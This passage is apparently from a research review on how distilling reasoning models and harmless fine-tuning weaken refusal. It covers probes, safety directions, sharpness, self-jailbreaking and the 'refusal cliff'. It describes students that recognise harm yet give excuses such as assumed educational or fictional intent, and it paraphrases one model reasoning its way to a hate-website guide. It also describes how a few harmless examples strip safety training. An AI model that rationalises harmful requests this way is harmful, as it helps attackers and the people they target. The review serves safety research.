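*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly warns about copying capabilities without the corresponding safety measures. But a student that doesn't copy its teacher's safeguards can still keep its own. CTGT's student became better at finance while its behaviour on political questions barely changed. A chat model trained on a teacher's mathematics could, in principle, keep its existing refusals in the same way.

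OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of distillation. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Hiding its models' exact reasoning could protect both public safety and OpenAI's business, so independent tests would be especially useful. These tests should measure how often each student refuses to help with an attack as well as how skilled it is at cybersecurity.

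## Does training erase refusal, or stop the model from using it?

A chat model needs some internal signal that a request for ransomware is harmful in order to refuse it, and that signal has to affect the reply. Training on reasoning traces could damage either part. The student might no longer distinguish the request from any other programming task, or it might still detect the harm but answer anyway because the signal no longer leads to a refusal.

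Saying that training "overwrote" a student's refusals could mean that training erased the student's ability to refuse or that it stopped the student from using it. The difference matters for repair, because restoring the connection between recognizing harm and refusing should take fewer examples than teaching the model again what is harmful.

The evidence so far suggests that training damages the model's ability to use refusal rather than erasing it. But this evidence comes from a handful of models, and some of the most direct tests used ordinary instructions rather than reasoning traces. Researchers also disagree about where in the model the damage is.

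### Harmless fine-tuning was already a known risk

More than a year before DeepSeek released R1, researchers knew that training on harmless data could weaken refusal. By then, people could fine-tune Meta's public Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a chat model on common, harmless datasets could make it less safe, though less so than training designed to break its safeguards.

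A distilled student could therefore refuse fewer harmful requests even if the reasoning traces it was trained on contained nothing unusual. The question is whether such traces do more damage than other harmless data, or a different kind of damage. Three later studies examined models' internals to find out, all using the HEx-PHI benchmark, which Qi and colleagues created.

### What the students still register

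A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer works on. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it.

Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the 3B and 7B Qwen models that had become less safe after training on AM-DeepSeek traces. One probe distinguished 300 harmful requests from 300 everyday instructions. Its accuracy was 0.98 for both models before the AM-DeepSeek training and about 0.98 afterwards.

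The other probe used only the harmful requests and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. Before training, it did better than always guessing the more common outcome in at least some layers, but after training it did no better in any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the students still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on this.

Harmful requests and everyday instructions differ in subject and vocabulary, so the harm probe could separate them without detecting harm itself. A stricter test would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share the same key words. Many of the students' harmful chains of thought mention safety concerns, which is some further evidence that the students still recognize harm.

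The decision probe's result is also less dramatic than it sounds. The 3B model originally refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was right about 91% of the time. At layer 18, where the probe first beat this baseline, it scored 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two requests. The paper's introduction says the refusal rate itself fell to chance level, but only the probe's accuracy fell to the baseline. The trained students still gave no harmful answer to at least about three-quarters of the requests.

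Timing could explain part of the drop. The probe read the hidden state before the reply began, but the trained students often wrote a chain of thought before answering. If that reasoning determined the answer, the earlier hidden state would no longer predict it. The 14B model fits this explanation because it almost never wrote a chain of thought, and its decision probe's peak rose from 95% to 97% after training. But the 14B model also stayed safe, so its result is equally consistent with training having damaged the decision in the other two models.

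### Movement along the safety direction

Probes show whether information is present. To measure how training had moved the hidden states, Zhu and colleagues first found a safety direction, which separates refusing from complying.

They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and paired each with two replies, a fixed refusal and the opening of a compliant answer. They ran both versions through the starting model and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The average difference gives the direction:

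s = (1/520) Σ (h_refuse − h_comply)

S = s / ‖s‖

Here h_refuse and h_comply are the two hidden states for one request, Σ adds up all 520 differences, and dividing by the length ‖s‖ gives S a length of 1. Each layer has its own S. Displacement then measures how far training moved a hidden state in that direction:

d = (h_after − h_before) · S

A negative d means the hidden state moved towards complying. For example, suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and S were (0.6, 0.8). A change of (−5, 0) would give d = −3. A change of (4, −3) is just as large but would give d = 0, because it is at right angles to S.

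Zhu and colleagues measured displacement in the layers where training changed the hidden states much more for harmful requests than for everyday instructions. In the 7B model, these were layers 15 to 19 of 28, counting from zero. Displacement was negative in all of them and averaged −7.08, as expected if training had pushed the model away from refusing.

The 3B model fits this pattern less well. In layers 20 to 26, displacement ranged from about −1.0 to +0.7 and averaged −0.013, although the model's harmful answers had risen almost as much as the 7B model's. In the next five layers, the hidden states moved towards refusal.

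A more direct test was to penalize displacement during training, which returned the 7B model's rate of harmful answers to its original level. In the 3B model, penalizing displacement in layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated it in those layers, but the rate of harmful answers only fell from 20.33% to 18.67%. Displacement in those layers therefore can't account for most of the 3B model's loss of safety, although extending the penalty to 14 layers did restore the model's safety.

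Zhu and colleagues also compared individual requests. Among the roughly 100 requests per model whose harmfulness score changed, the rank correlation between displacement and the change in score was 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B. They take this to mean that larger moves away from refusing went with more harmful answers. But displacement is negative for such moves, so a positive correlation should mean the opposite, unless they subtracted the later score from the earlier one. The order of subtraction is unclear from their description of the method.

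The direction may capture only part of refusal, because all 520 refusals used the same wording. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also reports that a single direction describes refusal less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Removing the direction made the reasoning models comply with more harmful requests, but it also damaged their general abilities, so the direction affects more than refusal.

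### Does better reasoning push against refusal?

The safety direction alone doesn't explain why training on mathematics would move a model away from refusing. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues examined a second direction, which separates correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics and science problems. They measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

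The cosine between the reasoning and refusal directions was positive in the earliest layers of both models, but negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B. It averaged about −0.13 in the chosen layers. This is a slight opposition, since moving the hidden state one unit towards better reasoning would take it about 0.13 units away from refusing. The opposition was much stronger in the last three layers of the 7B model, where the cosine was around −0.7.

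The second direction may not represent reasoning quality. The correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts, so the direction may partly separate text written by others from the model's own. The two groups also seem to cover different problems, since for the 3B model the 133 correct and 315 incorrect GPQA examples add up to exactly the 448 questions in the test. The direction could therefore also reflect question difficulty.

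The students' reasoning scores also barely changed. If training didn't move the students far towards better reasoning, a slight opposition between the directions would have had little effect on refusal. The negative cosine shows how reasoning training could weaken refusal, but not that it did in these students.

### A hundred ordinary examples

Much less training can remove most refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team behind DeepSeek's R1 paper) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 100 harmless examples. They also made two safer versions of each model, one trained on 256 additional safety examples and the other on about 10,000. Both versions started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on HEx-PHI.

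The harmless examples came from Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary fine-tuning datasets that contain instructions and answers, not long reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights for five passes with a batch size of 20, so each model received only about 25 updates.

| Model | ASR before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.20% | 75.40% | 66.90% |
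| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.70% | 71.00% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.60% | 64.50% |
| Qwen, original | 7.27% | 63.60% | 73.60% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.40% | 79.60% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.50% | 67.80% |

The extra safety training gave little protection, and the Llama and Qwen versions with 256 safety examples did worse than the originals. Other abilities also declined, but less. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original Llama fell from 68.64% to 55.01% and the original Qwen from 74.25% to 69.69%. Llama's drop of nearly 14 points after 25 updates suggests that the training was unusually disruptive for it.

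### Sharpness and the final layer

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a failure of routing, in which the model still represents a request as harmful but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. Part of their evidence comes from sharpness, a measure of how sensitive a behaviour is to small changes in the weights.

To calculate sharpness, imagine changing one block of weights slightly in some direction and seeing how fast the log-probability of the correct reply changes. Some directions matter much more than others. Sharpness is the average squared rate of change in the most sensitive direction:

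sharpness = max over v of E[(∇log p(reply | prompt) · v)²]

Here v is a unit vector in weight space, ∇ is again the gradient, and E is the average over 100 prompts. Guo and colleagues used harmful requests paired with refusals for safety, and science questions paired with correct answers for comparison.

After training on 100 Alpaca examples, safety sharpness in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before. On the science questions, it was only about 1.2 times as high. Sharpness for refusals fell further in the middle layers, so the increase was specific to the end of the network.

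Guo and colleagues argue that high sharpness makes refusal fragile because even a small update can disrupt it. But the increase in sharpness may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. If a model chooses between refusing and complying based on a single score, the log-probability of refusing changes with that score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. When p falls from 0.95 to 0.35, the square of that rate rises roughly 170-fold, from 0.0025 to about 0.42. A model could therefore show higher sharpness only because it refuses less often.

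The order of events is also a problem for the argument. Safety training had lowered sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 across most layers, so the models were least sensitive just before the harmless training broke them. High sharpness might explain further damage, but not why the first few updates did so much. The simple calculation also doesn't explain why sharpness falls in the middle layers while rising in the last.

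### A refusal signal that loses out

A second method shows the competition between refusing and complying more directly. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. They applied it just before the model's first word and compared the highest-scoring word from a list of refusal words with the highest-scoring one from a list of compliance words.

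In the safe version of Llama, the refusal score grew through the later layers and ended higher than the compliance score. After the Alpaca training, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal was still present but outweighed.

The logit lens only observes a model, so Guo and colleagues also intervened by copying hidden states between the safe and fine-tuned models. Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal score's original lead over compliance. Copying in the opposite direction removed the safe model's preference for refusing.

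The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about where the damage was. The model does almost no processing between the final hidden state and the choice of the next word, so copying that state would transfer most of the preference wherever the damage was. Copying a healthy state into a middle layer is a better test. This had a smaller effect, which suggests that the later layers had changed enough to undo it. But the effect may also be smaller because Guo and colleagues replaced the state at only one position in the text, so later layers could still draw on the altered states at other positions.

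### Recovery after harmless training

Guo and colleagues found that refusal recovered quickly. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. Recovery should have been slow if training had erased the knowledge needed to refuse.

Guo and colleagues also started each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The ASR fell from 85.70% to 34.85% for the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.60% to 2.12% for the version with 10,000. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so they take the drop as evidence that this information was still in the models.

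A model whose reply begins with "I'm sorry" may go on to refuse only because a refusal usually follows that phrase. It might refuse a request for a cake recipe for the same reason. To show that the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, researchers would also need to begin its replies to harmless requests with "I'm sorry" and find that it usually answers them anyway.

The ten-example result needs a similar comparison. Guo and colleagues checked that recovery mostly left general abilities intact, but their tests of knowledge and comprehension don't measure over-refusal. It would also help to train a pretrained-only model on the same ten examples. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, fast recovery would be weak evidence that the fine-tuned chat model had kept its ability to refuse.

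### Neurons shared by reasoning and safety

Another explanation is that reasoning and refusal depend on some of the same neurons, so improving one disturbs the other. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *When Thinking Backfires*, which introduced the term "reasoning-induced misalignment".

To find neurons involved in safety, they added an explicit statement of bad intent to each HEx-PHI request, such as a plan to use the answer for money laundering. This made refusal much more likely. They then selected the neurons that became most active when the statement was present and set their activity to zero.

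Switching off these neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.26 points and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.19. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2.19 points and accuracy by 7.32. This is good evidence that avoiding harmful answers and doing mathematics both depend on the selected neurons. However, the selection favoured highly active neurons, which may matter for many tasks, so random neurons with similar activity would have made a better comparison.

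To test whether training made the two abilities compete for these neurons, Yan and colleagues devised a measure called reciprocal activation shift (RAS):

RAS = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is how much the neurons' activity shrank on harmful requests after training, and b is how much it grew on mathematics problems. RAS is high only when both are high. If a and b are both 0.2, RAS is 0.2, but if a is 0.01 and b is 0.39, RAS is only about 0.02, even though their average is still 0.2.

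Yan and colleagues measured RAS at eight checkpoints in each training run. Its correlation with the rise in harmful answers was 0.89 for Qwen3-4B, 0.71 for OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini. The average was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. With eight points per model, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Quantities measured during a single run also tend to drift together, so they can be correlated without one causing the other.

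### Which habits in the traces do the damage?

Yan and colleagues have stronger evidence about the training data because they changed it and measured the result. They fine-tuned eight models on short worked solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. For comparison, they kept each problem's story but replaced its question with one the model could answer by copying a few words.

They also used two edited versions of longer solutions to GSM8K problems. In one, GPT-4o-mini removed what they call effort-minimising patterns, and in the other it added them. These patterns are looking for confirmation of a first answer instead of checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following instructions only in part. The table shows the change in harmful answers on HEx-PHI, in percentage points. The averages for the edited versions are calculated from the individual figures.

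| Model | Worked solutions | Copying only | Patterns removed | Patterns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | +4.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
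| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | +1.83 | +14.85 |

Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B became much less safe after copying, even without training on reasoning, though this is not visible in the average. But all eight models did worse after worked solutions than after copying, by 3 to 11 points. This consistency suggests worked solutions do extra damage, although they are also longer than the copied answers.

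Seven of the eight models were less safe with the patterns added than with them removed. The two edited versions of the traces had similar lengths, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. But the patterns were added deliberately, and a teacher's unedited traces may contain far fewer of them. If so, they would explain less of the safety loss in real students.

### Where the three accounts agree and conflict

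Some of the findings come from experiments in which the researchers changed something and observed the result, while others are only correlations, which test causes less directly.

| Finding | Method | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm remains detectable after training (Zhu and colleagues) | Probes | Correlation |
| Reasoning and safety directions slightly oppose each other (Zhu and colleagues) | Comparing directions | Correlation |
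| Limiting displacement can restore safety (Zhu and colleagues) | Penalty during training | Intervention |
| The refusal signal survives but is outweighed (Guo and colleagues) | Logit lens | Correlation |
| Late hidden states determine the first word (Guo and colleagues) | Copying hidden states | Intervention |
| Reasoning and safety share neurons (Yan and colleagues) | Switching neurons off | Intervention |
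| Competition for neurons tracks harmful answers (Yan and colleagues) | RAS | Correlation |
| Some reasoning habits make models less safe (Yan and colleagues) | Changing the training data | Intervention |

None of the three accounts describes a model that has lost all knowledge of harm. Yan and colleagues report some loss in Qwen3-4B, whose hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly after training on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues saw no such decline in their Qwen models.

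The use of different probes may explain this. Zhu and colleagues trained a new classifier after fine-tuning, which could detect any remaining difference between the two groups. Yan and colleagues used the average difference between the groups, which can shrink while enough information remains to tell them apart. The knowledge of harm could therefore have weakened without disappearing.

The accounts also differ on where the damage is. Guo and colleagues point to the final layer. Zhu and colleagues found that the last seven layers of the 7B Qwen model had changed more on everyday instructions than on harmful requests, and that the safety-specific changes were in earlier layers. The two studies differ in training data, training method and measure, so both could be right about their own models.

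A larger disagreement is over whether reasoning matters at all. Guo and colleagues removed most refusals by training on 100 ordinary instructions, while Yan and colleagues found that training on simple copying had almost no effect on average. Much of this gap is probably because Guo and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas Yan and colleagues used LoRA. When Guo and colleagues tried LoRA with 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate for the original Llama and Qwen models didn't rise.

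With LoRA, training on reasoning traces seems to harm safety more than training on ordinary instructions. Training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.27% to 9.09%. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, training on 10,000 reasoning traces raised the same model's rate of harmful answers by 12 points on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the amount of data and the training settings differed.

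Researchers also dispute the role of conflicting gradients. Earlier work blamed safety loss on a few unusual examples in harmless datasets, whose gradients resemble those of harmful training examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that least resembled harmful training. The original Llama model's attack success rate still reached 52.70%, compared with 76.20% for random examples. For the version with 256 safety examples, the rates were 54.20% and 83.00%.

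Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it. The results support this for unusual examples, but they don't rule out gradient conflict, because an example can look nothing like harmful training and still slightly weaken refusal. If many ordinary examples each have this small effect, removing the worst of them would reduce the loss of refusals but not prevent it.

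## How do distilled models reason their way to a harmful answer?

Many distilled models note in their chain of thought that a request is harmful, then give a reason to answer anyway. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies an excuse that a user would normally have to put in a jailbreak prompt. In their tests, between a fifth and three-fifths of harmful answers followed such an excuse. The rest came without one. Other experiments suggest that the first sentence of a model's reasoning can be enough to determine whether it refuses.

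### One request, sentence by sentence

Yong and Bach print a full chain of thought from the student s1.1-7B. The prompt is an undisguised request for instructions on creating a website that promotes racial hatred, with no innocent reason given.

The chain of thought has 26 sentences. The model first restates the request as a task to work out, then starts planning in the next few sentences, much as it would in solving a mathematics problem. In the sixth sentence, it writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places, and in the seventh it proposes making a mock website for educational purposes. Later, it guesses that the user is curious, is writing a story or is a student researching extremism, with several reminders to be careful in between. In the final answer, it describes such a website as illegal and unethical, then gives a step-by-step guide "for educational purposes or satire".

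Yong and Bach sorted excuses from five models into six types: assuming that the user means well, assuming that the user has an educational purpose, treating the request as hypothetical, treating it as fictional, pointing to possible good outcomes, and speculating about legal exceptions. s1.1's traces don't contain common phrases such as "maybe the user", so the students can't have copied them from there.

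When Yong and Bach added s1.1-7B's excuses to the harmful requests, the requests also got past the safety training of its starting model and of chat models from other families. s1.1-7B is therefore like the chat models in accepting weak excuses, but it also writes them without being prompted to.

### How common is self-jailbreaking?

Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in all nine of their reasoning models. These models had attack success rates of 60% to 95% on StrongREJECT, while the comparison models' rates were under 5%. Self-jailbreaking also appeared in UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, whose reasoning training used only RL, so it isn't limited to students trained on a teacher's traces.

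GPT-5 searched each chain of thought for excuses. To check its reliability, Yong and Bach annotated 250 chains containing nearly 8,300 sentences. Of the chains flagged by GPT-5, 93.9% contained an excuse, and GPT-5 found 93.0% of the chains that had one.

Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. GPT-5 found no excuse for complying in the reasoning behind the other 40% to 80%, and it missed too few excuses to account for a share that large.

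Yong and Bach give two reasons to think the models still recognised harm. First, in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. But in their instructions to GPT-5, they defined self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model "clearly understands" to be harmful. The definition therefore partly explains the high figure, which also excludes harmful answers given without a rationalisation.

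Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. All the prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Mixing in harmless requests that look harmful would make this a better test. The question also prompts the model to look for harm, which an ordinary request doesn't.

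Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same term more broadly and found a much higher rate. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, they gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and counted every case in which a model identified the risk but overrode that judgement later in its reasoning. These cases made up 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe replies.

In 57% of R1's cases, the model made no excuse about the user and treated adding a warning as enough to make an answer acceptable. In 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent. Those cases make up about 38% of all its unsafe replies, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The split was similar for DeepSeek's 70B student, at 59% and 39%. Even 38% may overstate self-jailbreaking in the narrower sense, because many WildJailbreak prompts already contain a cover story that the model only has to accept.

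### Do the excuses cause the harmful answers?

To study how an excuse affects s1.1-7B internally, Yong and Bach found two directions in the hidden states of the model it was trained from. One separates complying from declining, and the other separates classifying a request as harmful from classifying it as harmless. They found each direction by using pairs of opposing system prompts to produce the two kinds of response to XSTest questions, then averaging the difference between the hidden states. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.1, so a model can move towards complying without classifying the request as less harmful.

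They then ran a counterfactual test on 102 hand-annotated cases. Whenever s1.1-7B wrote an excuse, they kept the preceding text the same and had the model rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse. The table shows how far each version moved the hidden states along the two directions.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
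| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six types of excuse had the same two effects. Assuming that the user meant well lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it the least, by 1.9. These units have no everyday meaning.

This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they change its final answer, because these figures measure only hidden states. A direct test would be to let the model continue from each version of the sentence and count how often it refuses.

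The steering test comes closer to the answer itself. Just after an excuse, Yong and Bach added a multiple of the perceived-harm direction to the hidden states:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at one layer, v is the direction, and α sets the steering strength. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. Refusals became more common as α increased, and steering the model away from compliance had a similar effect. In the website example, steering changed the answer to a refusal that explained the legal and ethical problems.

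Steering shows that the student can still refuse after writing an excuse. A test on harmless requests is needed to show whether the steered student can still tell them from harmful ones. The same test is needed for the refusal phrases that Guo and colleagues added.

An excuse also doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Yong and Bach trained a version of s1.1-7B with added safety examples, and about 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse. They attribute this to its lower overall compliance, so the effect of an excuse seems to depend on how willing the model already is to comply.

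The measure of perceived harm is less reliable before the reasoning starts. In s1.1-7B, the harmful requests appeared safe when Yong and Bach built the direction from hidden states in the responses, but strongly unsafe when they built it from hidden states in the prompts. Perceived harm fell at the excuses with both methods, so the findings about changes during reasoning are more reliable.

### A refusal signal that drops at the last moment

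In the website example, perceived harm fell at several points in the reasoning. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sudden change, in which signs of refusal last through most of the chain of thought and then drop sharply at its end.

They trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from a hidden state in the model's last layer:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

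Here h is the hidden state at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The 256 training examples were refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. The probe was more than 95% accurate on examples not used in training. Yin and colleagues then applied it at each token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

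In models with poor safety results, including DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off, then fell steeply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the chain of thought. Before this "refusal cliff", the students' scores were similar to those of safer models in the same families. The drop was larger in deeper layers.

Safer models, including Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop in their scores at the end of their reasoning, and sometimes the scores rose. Reaching the end of the reasoning is therefore not enough to cause the drop.

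Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse until something suppresses that intention. However, their probe, like the harm probe that Zhu and colleagues used, learned from two groups of examples that differed in subject, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning might only mean that the text is about something harmful. The drop at the end could then reflect the compliant answer about to begin, even if the model had been heading towards it all along. Training the probe to distinguish harmful requests the model refused from harmful requests it answered would remove this ambiguity.

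The researchers also ran two causal tests. In the first, they cut the chain of thought short and inserted the closing markers early. The cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, so the removed reasoning had contributed to both the cliff and the failures to refuse.

In the second test, Yin and colleagues examined attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They passed each head's contribution at the cliff through the probe separately and found that a small number of heads strongly lowered the refusal score. Disabling the heads with the strongest effect, at a cut-off of 3%, reduced the ASR to below 10%. Without any intervention, DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students had ASRs of 31.2% and 32.0% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

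The heads therefore probably contribute to harmful answers, but they may not act only at the cliff, because the method scales a head's output at every token. Disabling heads can also damage a model's writing, and a garbled reply counts as harmless. For this reason, Yin and colleagues disabled no more than 3% of the heads when generating answers. They also acknowledge that the method may harm other abilities and that models can partly compensate for disabled heads.

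### How early is the outcome settled?

The refusal cliff shows when a probe's reading changes, but the model's answer may have been settled long before. Researchers can test this by stopping the reasoning at different points and sampling several continuations from each. If every continuation from a point ends the same way, the answer was already settled by then.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* first tested whether the chain of thought influences refusal. The researchers generated five chains for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests and five answers from each chain, then scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. For DeepSeek's distilled 8B model, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all the answers to a request, but 0.108 among answers that shared a chain. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003.

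Part of this reduction is a sampling effect, because five scores tend to show less spread than twenty-five. But the pattern is clear for some requests, such as one about identity theft, where two of the 8B student's five chains always led to full compliance and the other three always led to refusal.

The researchers then took 32 requests of this kind and regenerated the rest of the reply after each sentence of reasoning. The outcome was usually settled early for the 8B student, often by the first sentence, but emerged more gradually for GPT-OSS-20B.

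To test the first sentence directly, they made the student begin with a chosen opening and generated 15 replies. They tried the same openings on DeepSeek's 7B student. The table, which shortens the openings, gives average compliance scores for three requests.

| Request | Opening | 8B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
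| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create…" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create…" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Insulting a classmate | "I need to come up with…" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Insulting a classmate | "the user is asking for help…" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Openings that treated the request as the model's own problem usually led to compliance, while those that mentioned another person asking led to refusal. There were exceptions, such as an opening on identity theft that began "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" but scored only 0.18 on the 8B student.

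This pattern fits the idea that students learn from mathematics traces to start working on whatever the user asks. A student that starts this way, as s1.1-7B did with the hate website, may be partway to complying before its reasoning addresses who is asking or why. Researchers could test this by training two students on mathematics traces that are identical except for the first sentence, which would mention the user's request in only one of the two sets.

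The two DeepSeek students may respond alike because they learned from the same traces, but the researchers didn't test this by comparing them with R1 itself or with a model that had a different teacher. They also chose the 32 requests because the outcome depended on the chain of thought. For more clear-cut requests, the prompt alone may determine the outcome.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the chain of thought in four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself predicted the outcome much less accurately.

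Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and sampled eight answers from each shortened version. They measured disagreement among the answers as:

V = 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. V is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. On average, V was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning.

The reasoning text can make the outcome look more open than it is. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. In about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the sampled answers agreed before the switch.

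Some of the excuses Yong and Bach describe may therefore justify a harmful answer that was already settled, rather than cause it. But reasoning can still produce a predictable outcome, because a model may reach the same conclusion every time. Ri and colleagues also didn't test any of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the evidence from chosen opening sentences is more relevant to those models.

### Removing, shortening and extending the reasoning

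If a student's reasoning leads it to comply, removing the reasoning should make it safer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested this on DeepSeek's six original students by controlling how they reasoned:

- ZeroThink gave the student an empty chain of thought, so it had to answer immediately.
- LessThink gave it a single sentence, which said that the user had asked for this and that it could answer without much thought.
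- MoreThink blocked the student from ending its reasoning until it had tried ten times or written 10,000 tokens, with "Wait" sometimes added to keep it going.

The table shows the share of responses to StrongREJECT's plain requests that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, labelled safe. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama-Guard because its labels matched human judgements 88.2% of the time, more often than those of three alternatives.

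| Student | Normal reasoning | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| Llama 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

Every distilled model was safest with no reasoning, a setting called ZeroThink. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, ZeroThink also raised the share of safe responses from 48.8–67.2% with normal reasoning to 89.2–98.8%.

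Some of the improvement comes from how the responses were scored. Jiang and colleagues judged the whole response, including the chain of thought, so a student with an empty chain can fail only on its answer. In a separate analysis covering the students and R1, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe chain of thought but a safe answer. But another 36.5% had an unsafe answer, so the scoring can't explain the whole gain. Nearly all the unsafe answers followed unsafe reasoning.

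The LessThink results suggest that the wording of the reasoning matters as well as its length. LessThink's one sentence of reasoning states that the model can answer, yet five of the six students gave safe responses at least 94% of the time. The sentence also mentions the user, as did the openings that led to refusal in the identity-theft example. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare different sentences, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of having almost no reasoning.

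The ZeroThink results are surprising because five of these students started from pretrained-only models with no safety training. DeepSeek's general training samples may have included refusals without a chain of thought, which an empty chain would bring out. Alternatively, some of the smaller students may have given answers too poor to be harmful. This second explanation doesn't apply to the 70B student, which refused nearly every request on the same benchmark when Zhao and colleagues made it answer directly.

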